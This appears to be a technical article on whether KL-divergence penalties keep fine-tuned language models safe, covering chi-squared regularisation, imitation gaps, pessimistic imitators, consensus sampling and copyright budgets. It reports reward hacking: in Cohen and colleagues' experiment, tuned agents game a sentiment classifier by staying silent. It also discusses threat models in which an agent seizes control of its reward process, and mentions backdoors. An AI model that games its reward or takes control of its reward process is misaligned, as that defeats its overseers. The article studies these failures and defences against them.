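Over-optimisation doesn't require extreme rewards. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is right about 399 of every 400 answers from the reference model, but overrates the remaining one by a full point. Its root-mean-square error on those answers is only 0.05. If tuning raises the share of overrated answers from 0.25% to 30%, the tuned model's average score is 0.30 too high, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 1.19 nats.

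The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to this kind of drift. It is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference's answers. Adding 1 to it gives the average density ratio over the tuned model's answers, which measures how well data from the reference cover the tuned model. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, its density ratio is 10,000. That answer adds 0.01 × log 10,000, or about 0.09, to the KL divergence, and about 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, to the chi-squared divergence. The reward model's training data contain hardly any examples of such an answer, so its score is close to a guess.

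Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the error in the tuned model's average reward is at most

√(1 + chi-squared divergence) × root-mean-square error on the training data

The tuned model's average error equals the average, under the reference, of the error times the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 + chi-squared) times the root-mean-square error under the reference. In the example above, 1 + chi-squared is 36.5, so the bound is 6.04 × 0.05 = 0.302, almost exactly the true error.

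Developers often clip the log ratio at some threshold to keep training stable, which weakens the KL penalty further. With a threshold of 5, an answer that has become a million times as likely incurs a penalty of 5β instead of 13.8β. Tang and colleagues show that the resulting error doesn't shrink with more prompts or samples.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025), Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose penalising both divergences together. If rewards span a range R, the exact solution then makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this lowers the cap from 22,000 to 11. In the ladder question with the same β, the probability of the dangerous answer rises to 10%, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty alone.

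The chi-squared term therefore also helps with the first promise. A chi-squared divergence of 1 implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats. A KL limit of 0.69 nats alone would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 6.8%, but the chi-squared limit holds it to 0.1%.

Huang and colleagues' training method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. It also clips extreme values. They prove that χPO does nearly as well as any other model that the data cover well. Its shortfall grows with the square root of that model's average density ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The reference itself has an average ratio of 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the reference. This is almost the form of the second promise that a developer would want. The corresponding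 results for DPO depend on how well the data cover every model it might choose, including terrible ones. In one constructed case, going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons cuts χPO's shortfall tenfold but only halves DPO's, even with the best β for each.

The guarantee assumes that the comparisons come from the reference, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal solution. It also requires a lot of data. With rewards from 0 to 1, a million candidate models, 10,000 comparisons and 99% confidence, it still allows the fine-tuned model to fall short of the reference by about 0.63 times a constant that Huang and colleagues leave unspecified. The bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

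They compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, in experiments they describe as preliminary. The table gives each method's win rate, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

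In the first row, which is the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. A developer who already stops DPO at the right time would gain little from χPO on this task, but knowing when to stop requires a trustworthy measure of quality. χPO still over-optimised somewhat, with its win rate falling by 8.5 points between one and four passes at the larger β.

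### Preference data from another distribution

The coverage argument works best if the reference model wrote the answers that people compared. But Tang and colleagues note that preference data often come from earlier models or a mixture of several. If the deployment prompts also differ from those in the labelled data, Tang and colleagues' bound includes another factor for how rare the deployment prompts were in that data.

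Such a mismatch is especially harmful when users want different things. Standard RLHF fits a single reward, as if every comparison came from the same person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that RLHF delivers. It proves that under a KL limit, distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. The proof uses three answers. The reference model gives two of them almost half the probability each and the third almost none. The KL limit is log 2, just enough to move nearly all the probability onto one of the first two, and RLHF moves it onto the one with lower average utility.

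An invented case shows how the comparisons can mislead. Answer A has a utility of 1 for half of users and 0 for the rest, answer B has a utility of 0.1 for everyone, and answer C has a utility of 0 for everyone. Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry model after multiplying utilities by 20. B then beats C in 88% of comparisons, but A beats C in only 75% because half of users are indifferent between A and C. If nearly all the data compare A or B with C, the fitted reward ranks B above A, and RLHF trains the model to give B. Average utility is then 0.1, when A would have given 0.5. A beats B in 56% of direct comparisons, though, and most of the comparisons would have been direct if the reference nearly always wrote A or B.

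Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the distribution that generated the preference data and the reference, and isn't inherent in RLHF. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the reward. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the density ratio between the two distributions. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to B times the sharpness of people's choices. With no mismatch, it is proportional to the sharpness alone, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

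*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The loss should therefore be moderate for a developer who collects fresh comparisons of the SFT model's own answers. For a developer who reuses another model's preference data, B could be large, because it depends on the largest ratio over whole answers. The KL penalty doesn't depend on where the preference data came from, so it doesn't measure this mismatch.

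## Why closeness to the base model is not closeness to the demonstrators

The safety argument would ideally measure drift from the demonstrators, but the usual penalties and budgets measure it from a model that imitates them. Even if the imitation is good, a tuned model that is close to it in KL divergence is not necessarily close to the demonstrators.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

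Pretraining and SFT both make KL(demonstrators ‖ model) small, a quantity that hardly penalises a model for writing things the demonstrators never would. The safety argument depends on KL(tuned ‖ demonstrators) being small, which is an average over what the tuned model writes.

Suppose the demonstrators never do X, the base model does X 1% of the time, and fine-tuning changes nothing. KL(demonstrators ‖ base) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, and KL(tuned ‖ base) is zero, but KL(tuned ‖ demonstrators) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use an example like this to prove that both divergences from the base model can be arbitrarily small while the tuned model's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence between two distributions can exceed the sum of their divergences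 from a third.

The infinite figure overstates the danger here, since the tuned model still does X only once in 100 answers. It is more worrying that an optimiser allowed to move the model up to 1 nat from the base model can raise the probability of X from 1% to 36%.

The imitation would have to be extremely good to prevent this. If a model gives a total probability of m to answers that the demonstrators never write, KL(demonstrators ‖ model) may be as low as −log(1 − m), which is about m when m is small. Guaranteeing that m is below one in a million therefore requires a divergence of no more than about a millionth of a nat over the whole answer. Nobody could confirm this, because the expected loss on held-out demonstrations equals the divergence plus the demonstrators' entropy, which nobody knows so precisely. KL(model ‖ demonstrators) is even harder to measure. *Learning safe, constrained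 policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that calculating KL(learner ‖ expert) requires access to the expert's policy, and the developer has only the expert's demonstrations.

For a very simple imitator, *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the divergence in the direction that matters for safety. The imitator counts how often the expert took each action in each situation, then smooths the counts so that no action has zero probability. If smoothing adds one imaginary observation per action, with 100 possible actions and 900 real observations, an action the expert never took gets a probability of 0.1%. But the bound includes the divergence from a uniformly random choice to the expert, which is infinite if the expert would never take some action. So the bound doesn't cover such actions, which matter most for a safety argument.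 That term also has the greatest weight in situations with few observations, and in a completely new situation the imitator acts at random.

### What a fine-tuned imitator adds to human writing

Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, measured how far SFT models' outputs are from the text the models are trained to imitate. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 185,000 cleaned web documents and compared their outputs with human documents kept out of training. The table gives results at several sampling temperatures, where 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

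| Source | Texts containing non-English characters | Texts with three sentences in a row that start with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 53.3% |
| SFT, temperature 0.8 | 3.2% | 43.8% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 9.1% | 29.9% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 36.5% | 16.3% |

At a temperature of 1, the model repeated sentence openings about as often as people do, but more than a third of its texts contained stray characters, such as a Chinese or Korean word in the middle of an English sentence. Lowering the temperature removed most of the stray characters but made the writing repetitive.

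The stray characters illustrate the mismatch in direction. From the percentages alone, KL(model ‖ humans) must be at least 1.86 nats per text, while KL(humans ‖ model) could be as low as 0.45. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 0.45 nats is less than 0.0005 nats per token, which corresponds to roughly one stray character every 2,200 tokens and would barely affect the training loss.

Rosmine also used another language model to judge whether the human's text or the SFT model's was better. A perfect imitator would win half of these comparisons. The 14-billion-parameter SFT model won about a quarter, even at its best settings. These figures come from Rosmine, who sells a competing training method. The Qwen3 models had also had instruction training before the SFT, so SFT may not be responsible for the whole gap. Rosmine's own method, designed to match the distribution of human text, still left stray characters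 in 8.1% of texts. The detectors described earlier can also tell base-model text from human text, which suggests that imitation is far from exact.

### Simple acts in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues argue, in a paper from the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, that an optimiser would still have enough room to misbehave even if larger models and more data closed this gap and produced an ideal imitator.

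The paper's ideal is a Bayesian imitator. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose their actions, weights each one by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted those actions so far, and averages the hypotheses' predictions using these weights. In the version the paper analyses, Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could produce such predictions. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

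The argument starts with how this imitator handles a new situation. Suppose it has been trained on years of help desk conversations, and one day every customer writes in verse. No customer had done this before, so the data fit "the staff answer as usual" and "the staff answer as usual, but fall silent when customers write in verse" equally well. A careful imitator can't rule out silence, even if the real staff would never respond that way. It gives much less weight to the staff reciting a particular long string of digits, because that hypothesis takes a longer program.

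An optimiser can then select a behaviour that the imitator left possible and make it the tuned model's normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues add that maximising reward is simple to describe, so the imitator gives it more weight than most other strange behaviour. They also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, because an agent acting in the real world might get it permanently only by taking control of the process that issues the reward and stopping people from interfering.

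Their main theorem puts a limit on what this costs in KL. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U the reward function, E an event that has never happened before, and ξ the imitator's probability for the history so far. As soon as E happens, for any level of expected reward v below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds v and satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitator) < (K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d) × log 2

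The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. Expected reward here means what the imitator's own model of the world predicts. (The published version divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that is also true.)

The proof pairs every program on the imitator's list with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the demonstrators will follow a high-reward policy. If the twin needs Δ extra bits of code, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before E can't change that proportion, because the two programs predicted the same things. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore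 at most Δ × log 2. With 100 extra bits, that is 69 nats, however many actions the policy takes.

A ratio cap doesn't exclude this policy either if C is at least 2^Δ. A cap of 64, as in best-of-64 sampling, could still keep the policy's probability low if the imitator gives it a tiny probability.

### Why more demonstrations hardly help

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the theorem and matters only indirectly. Simple events tend to happen early, so the events that have never happened become more complex as the history grows. This raises K(E), and so raises the budget a developer could safely allow. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

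The proof uses the step count, because reaching step T is an event that has never happened before, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. After t steps, the next power of two comes no later than step 2t, and describing it takes little more than describing its exponent. If the history grows from a million steps to a trillion, the exponent grows from about 20 to about 40, which takes roughly one more bit to describe. A million times as much data would therefore raise the safe budget by about 0.7 nats.

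The agent uses none of the budget while it waits, because it can copy the imitator exactly until the event occurs. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so limiting a fine-tuned model's distance from the base model would also limit its distance from the demonstrators. But such a limit wouldn't solve the problem, because an optimiser under it puts all its extra probability on the actions with the highest reward, as the ladder example showed. Cohen and colleagues prove this by showing that if the optimiser had raised the probability of any action with a lower reward, it could move a little of that increase to a reward-optimal action, which would raise the reward without increasing the distance.

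### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, a tuned agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

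They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a limit into the agent's network. The agent could drift a total of 10 or 20 nats from Mixtral in each conversation, and the network determined how much of the remainder to use on each token. They ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned far less reward than the others.

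A pleasant, encouraging teacher would have earned a good reward, but the agents learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that many more fit into a conversation. For example, 240 tokens can hold six exchanges of 40 tokens, which earn at most 6 points, or 24 empty exchanges of 10 tokens, which earn 12. The agents allowed 20 nats of drift also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Those allowed 10 nats couldn't make that change within their limit, and they said nothing less reliably.

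Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once the silence was established, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. The policy in the theorem's proof similarly adds most of its divergence when it switches behaviour and very little afterwards.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair, with 95% confidence intervals.

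| Pair | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens, kept the total divergence budgets the same and trained the agents further. The average divergence per token halved, but empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

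### How much the theorem and the experiment establish

The experiment was meant to illustrate a gap between the imitator, Mixtral, and the people it imitates, but the evidence for that gap is indirect. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that the agent's divergence from the human data exceeds 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral doesn't.

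That inference works for an agent that always falls silent. If an agent fell silent in only half its conversations, the human rate of silence would have to be below about one in two billion before silence alone implied more than 10 nats. The human rate is also unclear. Mixtral's demonstrators include everyone whose text ended up in its training data, and a blank dialogue worksheet for pupils would look much like a silent conversation. Mixtral may also be right to predict more silence after several empty turns, because a human text that had got that far would probably continue the same way. Only the probability Mixtral assigns to the start of the silence can show a fault in its imitation.

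The agents' behaviour still got worse within limits on drift that many people would have considered tight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. In this case, the classifier happened to give high scores to silence, which is simple.

The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which no one can run and no language model uses. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry us as learning systems become more careful. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. These arguments make the theorem relevant, but they don't tell us how much probability a real network assigns to a given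 strange act, which could be far more or far less than the ideal imitator would assign.

A budget of 20 nats corresponds to 29 bits of extra program. A search procedure and Bayes' rule would probably need hundreds of bits in most programming languages, and 300 bits would make the theorem's limit 208 nats. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a single answer with a budget of 10 or 20 nats. It is more relevant to an agent with one long, unbroken history, because an allowance of just 0.0002 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over a million tokens, which is roughly the limit.

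The test used one toy task and one model from 2023 with a small trained network attached. It measured drift from a raw base model, while RLHF usually measures drift from an SFT model, which may give odd continuations less probability. The paper's opening claim that all leading language models are tuned with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model is also out of date, since many of the RLVR recipes Lambert describes have no such penalty.

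One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper compared the result to adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In both cases an optimiser exploits a faulty score while staying close to something normal. The reader suggested checking whether the text looks normal at several scales, including token by token and in summary. A summary of the silent lessons would look strange. A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, suspected that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. On this view, it keeps the English natural but does little to restrain a model's longer-term plans, so a model could still reason its way to cheating on its reward in well-written paragraphs.

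### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator to the design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). That imitator underestimates the probability of every action, and with the remaining probability a demonstrator chooses the action instead.

The ladder question shows how it works. Suppose two hypotheses about the demonstrators remain plausible, with weights of 70% and 30%.

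| Answer | Hypothesis A (70%) | Hypothesis B (30%) | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a longer ladder | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Hire a roofer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Use a pole from the ground | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Stand the ladder on a table | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask a demonstrator | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The Bayesian imitator averages over the hypotheses, so it gives the table answer a probability of 3%. An optimiser could then give that answer every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of only log(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the smallest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns, which is zero for the table answer, so an optimiser under any finite KL limit can never give it.

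The imitator counts a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, the true hypothesis stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

As long as the truth is on the list, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. Replacing the demonstrators' probabilities with smaller ones can only increase the density ratios, so

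KL(tuned ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(tuned ‖ demonstrators)

Any budget that a developer enforces against the imitator therefore also holds against the demonstrators, so the lack of a triangle inequality no longer matters. The same is true of ratio caps, because if no answer is more than C times as likely as it is under the pessimistic imitator, none is more than C times as likely as it is under the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

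The protection is complete only for things the demonstrators would never do. If they do something one time in a million, a KL budget of 5 nats still allows the model to do it with a probability of up to 41%, the same limit that would apply if the developer could measure drift from the demonstrators directly.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She chooses each feature for each client with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 hypotheses about her. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop following the right pattern. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

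The theorem about requests for help guarantees much less than this performance. It proves that the cubed probability of asking at each step, summed over all time, has a finite expected total, so requests must become rarer. In the travel example, however, the bound on that total is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so an imitator could ask at every step for longer than the age of the universe and still satisfy it.

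They also bound the probability of bad events when the imitator and its human helper act together. At each step, the imitator chooses an action with at most the demonstrator's probability, and if it asks for help, the demonstrator might choose the same action. The combined probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the chance of asking. These factors multiply across steps. The theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely, but over all 32,768 steps of the travel example, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

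The theory requires one hypothesis on the list to describe the demonstrators exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The developer must also choose α without knowing how much prior weight the true hypothesis had, and someone must be available to answer when the imitator asks for help. If the plausible hypotheses agree on 99% of the probability for every token, the imitator has only a 0.66% chance of completing a 500-token response without asking.

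No one knows how to build a practical version for language models. Developers can train one network that predicts well, but the pessimistic imitator needs every plausible account of the demonstrators, including those that differ only in situations that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step towards this, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data might all give the same simple act too much probability, in which case taking the smallest probability wouldn't rule it out.

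Even a perfect version of the plan would limit what the tuned model could achieve. A reader of the paper objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another reader answered that anyone who can generalise from past rewards to a new situation can probably generalise from past behaviour too. The response was that rewards generalise further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have tried the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They aim for a system that avoids catastrophe and is "decently" superhuman, and they don't claim to have a route to the best possible performance.

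### Agreement among several models

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can't ask for help but can abstain when it is unsure. It learns only when it can guarantee that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic, which roughly means when the situation isn't too different from those it already knows. The theory covers bandit problems, in which the agent makes a series of separate choices, and this setting is much simpler than language.

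*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that developers can run on existing models. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but developers don't need to know which. In each round, it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

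With two models, s = 1 and one round, the algorithm outputs each answer with the smaller of the two probabilities the models give it. If hypotheses A and B in the table were models, the algorithm would match the pessimistic imitator, except that it would abstain 20% of the time instead of asking for help. With five rounds, it would abstain only 0.03% of the time. But extra rounds weaken the guarantee, because with R rounds the probability of any harmful event can be up to R times its average probability under the s safest models. R therefore caps the ratio between those two probabilities.

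Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third invisibly embedded an invented credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0, which made its images easy to distinguish.

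Long text is much harder, since two harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same paragraph. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially with output length. If two models overlap by 0.66%, the algorithm with s = 1 needs about 105 rounds to answer half the time, and the guarantee then allows 105 times the safer model's risk. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap in tightly constrained formats, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. They also expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

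## Long outputs and repeated queries, with copyright guarantees as the test case

Longer outputs weaken several of the guarantees above, and researchers have worked out the consequences most fully for copyright. In copyright cases, the forbidden output is a known text, such as a passage from a novel, so a developer can compute its reference probability exactly, even when it is 10⁻⁶⁹, which is far too small to measure by sampling. Developers can only estimate the reference probability of harmful instructions.

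Copyright is also an easy case because a copied passage is so improbable under a model that has never seen it. A 50-token passage typically has a surprisal of about 160 nats under such a model, while a one-in-a-million harm has a surprisal of only 13.8 nats. A budget too loose to prevent copying of the passage is therefore also too loose to keep that harm rare.

### Near-access-freeness

To prove infringement under US law, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Two authors who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns the access requirement into a limit on drift. For each copyrighted work, the developer names a safe model that never had access to that work. A model is k-near-access-free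 if, for every prompt and every work, its divergence from that work's safe model is at most k bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

The definition allows different measures of divergence. If k limits the logarithm of the largest density ratio, the ratio argument from earlier gives, for any event E,

P_model(E) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(E)

With k = 20, a passage that the safe model would write once in 10³⁰ answers has a probability of at most about one in 10²⁴. If k limits the KL divergence instead, Vyas and colleagues must also assume that the log ratio is close to its average for nearly all outputs. This assumption excludes the models from the section on average divergence that match the reference except for one rare answer that has become much more likely.

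The bound depends on the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the bound does not rule out copying. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for text a user pastes into it.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute, so the method instead splits the training data into two halves and trains one model on each. If no work appears in both halves, then for any given work, at least one of the models was trained without it. The protected model gives each answer the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, these smaller probabilities add up to 1 minus the total variation distance between the models, so rescaling multiplies each by 1/(1 − total variation), and k is the base-2 logarithm of that factor.

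Suppose two models each recite a different memorised text half the time and otherwise sample from a distribution they share. For each memorised text, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero, so the protected model recites neither text, and k is 1 bit. If a work can appear in up to m training documents, the developer needs m + 1 separate models.

A second version draws answers from a model trained on all the data and rejects any answer that is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under one of the safe models. Vyas and colleagues tried it on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training set. With a threshold of k = 500 bits, it rejected 3.5% of the samples, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. That threshold is far below the surprisal of a typical image, which they estimated at about 7,680 bits.

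For text, it is hard to compute the smaller of the two models' probabilities over whole answers, so they applied the method one token at a time. With two models of 350 million parameters, k averaged 0.23 bits per token, while the average uncertainty about the next token was 3.2 bits. They argued roughly that the probability of copying a text falls exponentially with its length, because each token adds far more surprisal than it adds to k.

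That average comes from ordinary text, and the two models differ most on passages that only one has memorised. Suppose the first model gives each token of a memorised 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the second gives it 0.01, and both give all other tokens the same relative probabilities. The rule takes the smaller probability for each token, which is 0.01 for the memorised token and adds up to 0.01 for all the others. After rescaling, the memorised token has a probability of 0.5, so the protected model reproduces the whole passage with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. If the developer could apply the same rule to whole answers, the probability would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹⁹.

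### Budgets that grow with every token

Log density ratios add up over the tokens of an answer, and averaging that sum over the tuned model's outputs gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(whole answers) = Σ average KL(next token, given the text so far)

The sum runs over the positions in the answer, and each average is over the openings that the tuned model writes. The rule is exact, so a method that permits k nats of drift at every token permits kT nats over T tokens, and a model that drifts by the full k nats at every token reaches that total.

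Anchored decoding, which He and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a copyright defence with a budget of this kind. It combines an anchor, a small model trained on openly licensed text, with a stronger model that may have memorised protected books. At each token, the decoder moves from the anchor's probabilities towards the stronger model's as far as its allowance permits. The allowance grows by k nats per token, and any unused part carries over.

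*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares such budgets with the texts they are supposed to protect. The anchor's median surprisal for 758 passages of 64 tokens each, taken from 16 novels, was 204.8 nats, or about 3.2 nats per token. For a 50-token window, the median was 159.8 nats. Anchored decoding's designers set k to 3 and allowed answers of up to 200 tokens, so the guarantee permits 600 nats, which is more than the surprisal of any of the 758 passages.

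As the section on average divergence showed, a KL budget at or above an event's surprisal does not limit the event's probability. Vijayavallabh points out that the threshold is the same for every Rényi divergence, including the logarithm of the largest ratio. The model that reaches the threshold makes every text in the event more likely by the same factor, so all these divergences have the same value. Measuring the 600 nats with another Rényi divergence would therefore not help.

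For 200-token answers, the guarantee for a typical 50-token window becomes vacuous once k reaches 0.8. For 1,000-token answers, that would happen at 0.16, because the budget grows with the length of the answer while the window stays the same size.

The decoder stayed within its budget in every one of more than 100,000 runs. On ordinary prompts with k = 3, it used 165 nats on average, still slightly more than the window's surprisal. At higher settings, its use levelled off at 171 nats, or 0.86 per token, because it was already using the stronger model unchanged at nearly every token.

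Vijayavallabh also tested when copying starts, using nine pairs of an anchor and a model that had memorised protected passages. The test counted copying as started once the decoder reproduced 1% of the passages' words in long, nearly exact runs. Copying started when k was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the anchor's surprisal per token. This is about what one would expect, since reciting a memorised passage requires a drift from the anchor roughly equal to the passage's surprisal. The guarantee for the whole extracted text became vacuous at about the same point. The guarantee for a 50-token window became vacuous much earlier, at 0.08 to 0.17 times the surprisal per token, so over a wide range of settings it excluded nothing even though little copying occurred. The starting point also depends on the memorising model, and changing only how long one of these models was fine-tuned moved it from 0.88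 to 1.35 times the surprisal per token. Two of the preprint's predictions about the mechanism failed.

The work is a single-author preprint that lists no journal or conference, so its measurements may not have been peer reviewed. It includes a correction to an earlier draft, described below. Anyone with the anchor and the passages can repeat the comparison of 600 nats with the passages' surprisal, so accepting it requires little trust in the rest of the study.

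A developer could instead fix the total budget regardless of the answer's length. The chain rule then implies that the tuned model must be almost identical to the reference for most tokens in a long answer. With a total budget of K nats, the average number of tokens at which the next-token divergence exceeds ε is at most K/ε. A budget of 4 nats therefore allows the divergence to exceed 0.1 nats at no more than 40 tokens on average, even in an answer of 10,000 tokens.

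In the preprint's main comparison, anchored decoding at k = 0.5 limited the probability of copying in a typical window to 63%. But a language model judge rated its answers no better than the anchor's own, so this budget was already too small to improve the answers visibly, even though it ruled out only a little copying.

### Choosing among whole drafts

If a system samples n drafts from the anchor and serves one of them, its budget is log n however long the drafts are, by the earlier union-bound argument. The selector can judge each draft as a whole, whereas a token-by-token decoder has to choose each token without seeing how the answer ends.

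| Method, for answers of up to 200 tokens | Budget, nats | Limit on the probability of a typical 50-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored decoding, k = 0.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Anchored decoding, k = 3 | 600 | none |
| Anchored decoding, k = 10 | 2,000 | none |
| One of 8 drafts | 2.08 | 10^(−68.5) |
| One of 64 drafts | 4.16 | 10^(−67.6) |

The contrast arises partly because selection satisfies a cap on the probability ratio, while anchored decoding satisfies only a limit on KL divergence. A ratio cap of 100 nats would limit the window's probability to about e⁻⁶⁰.

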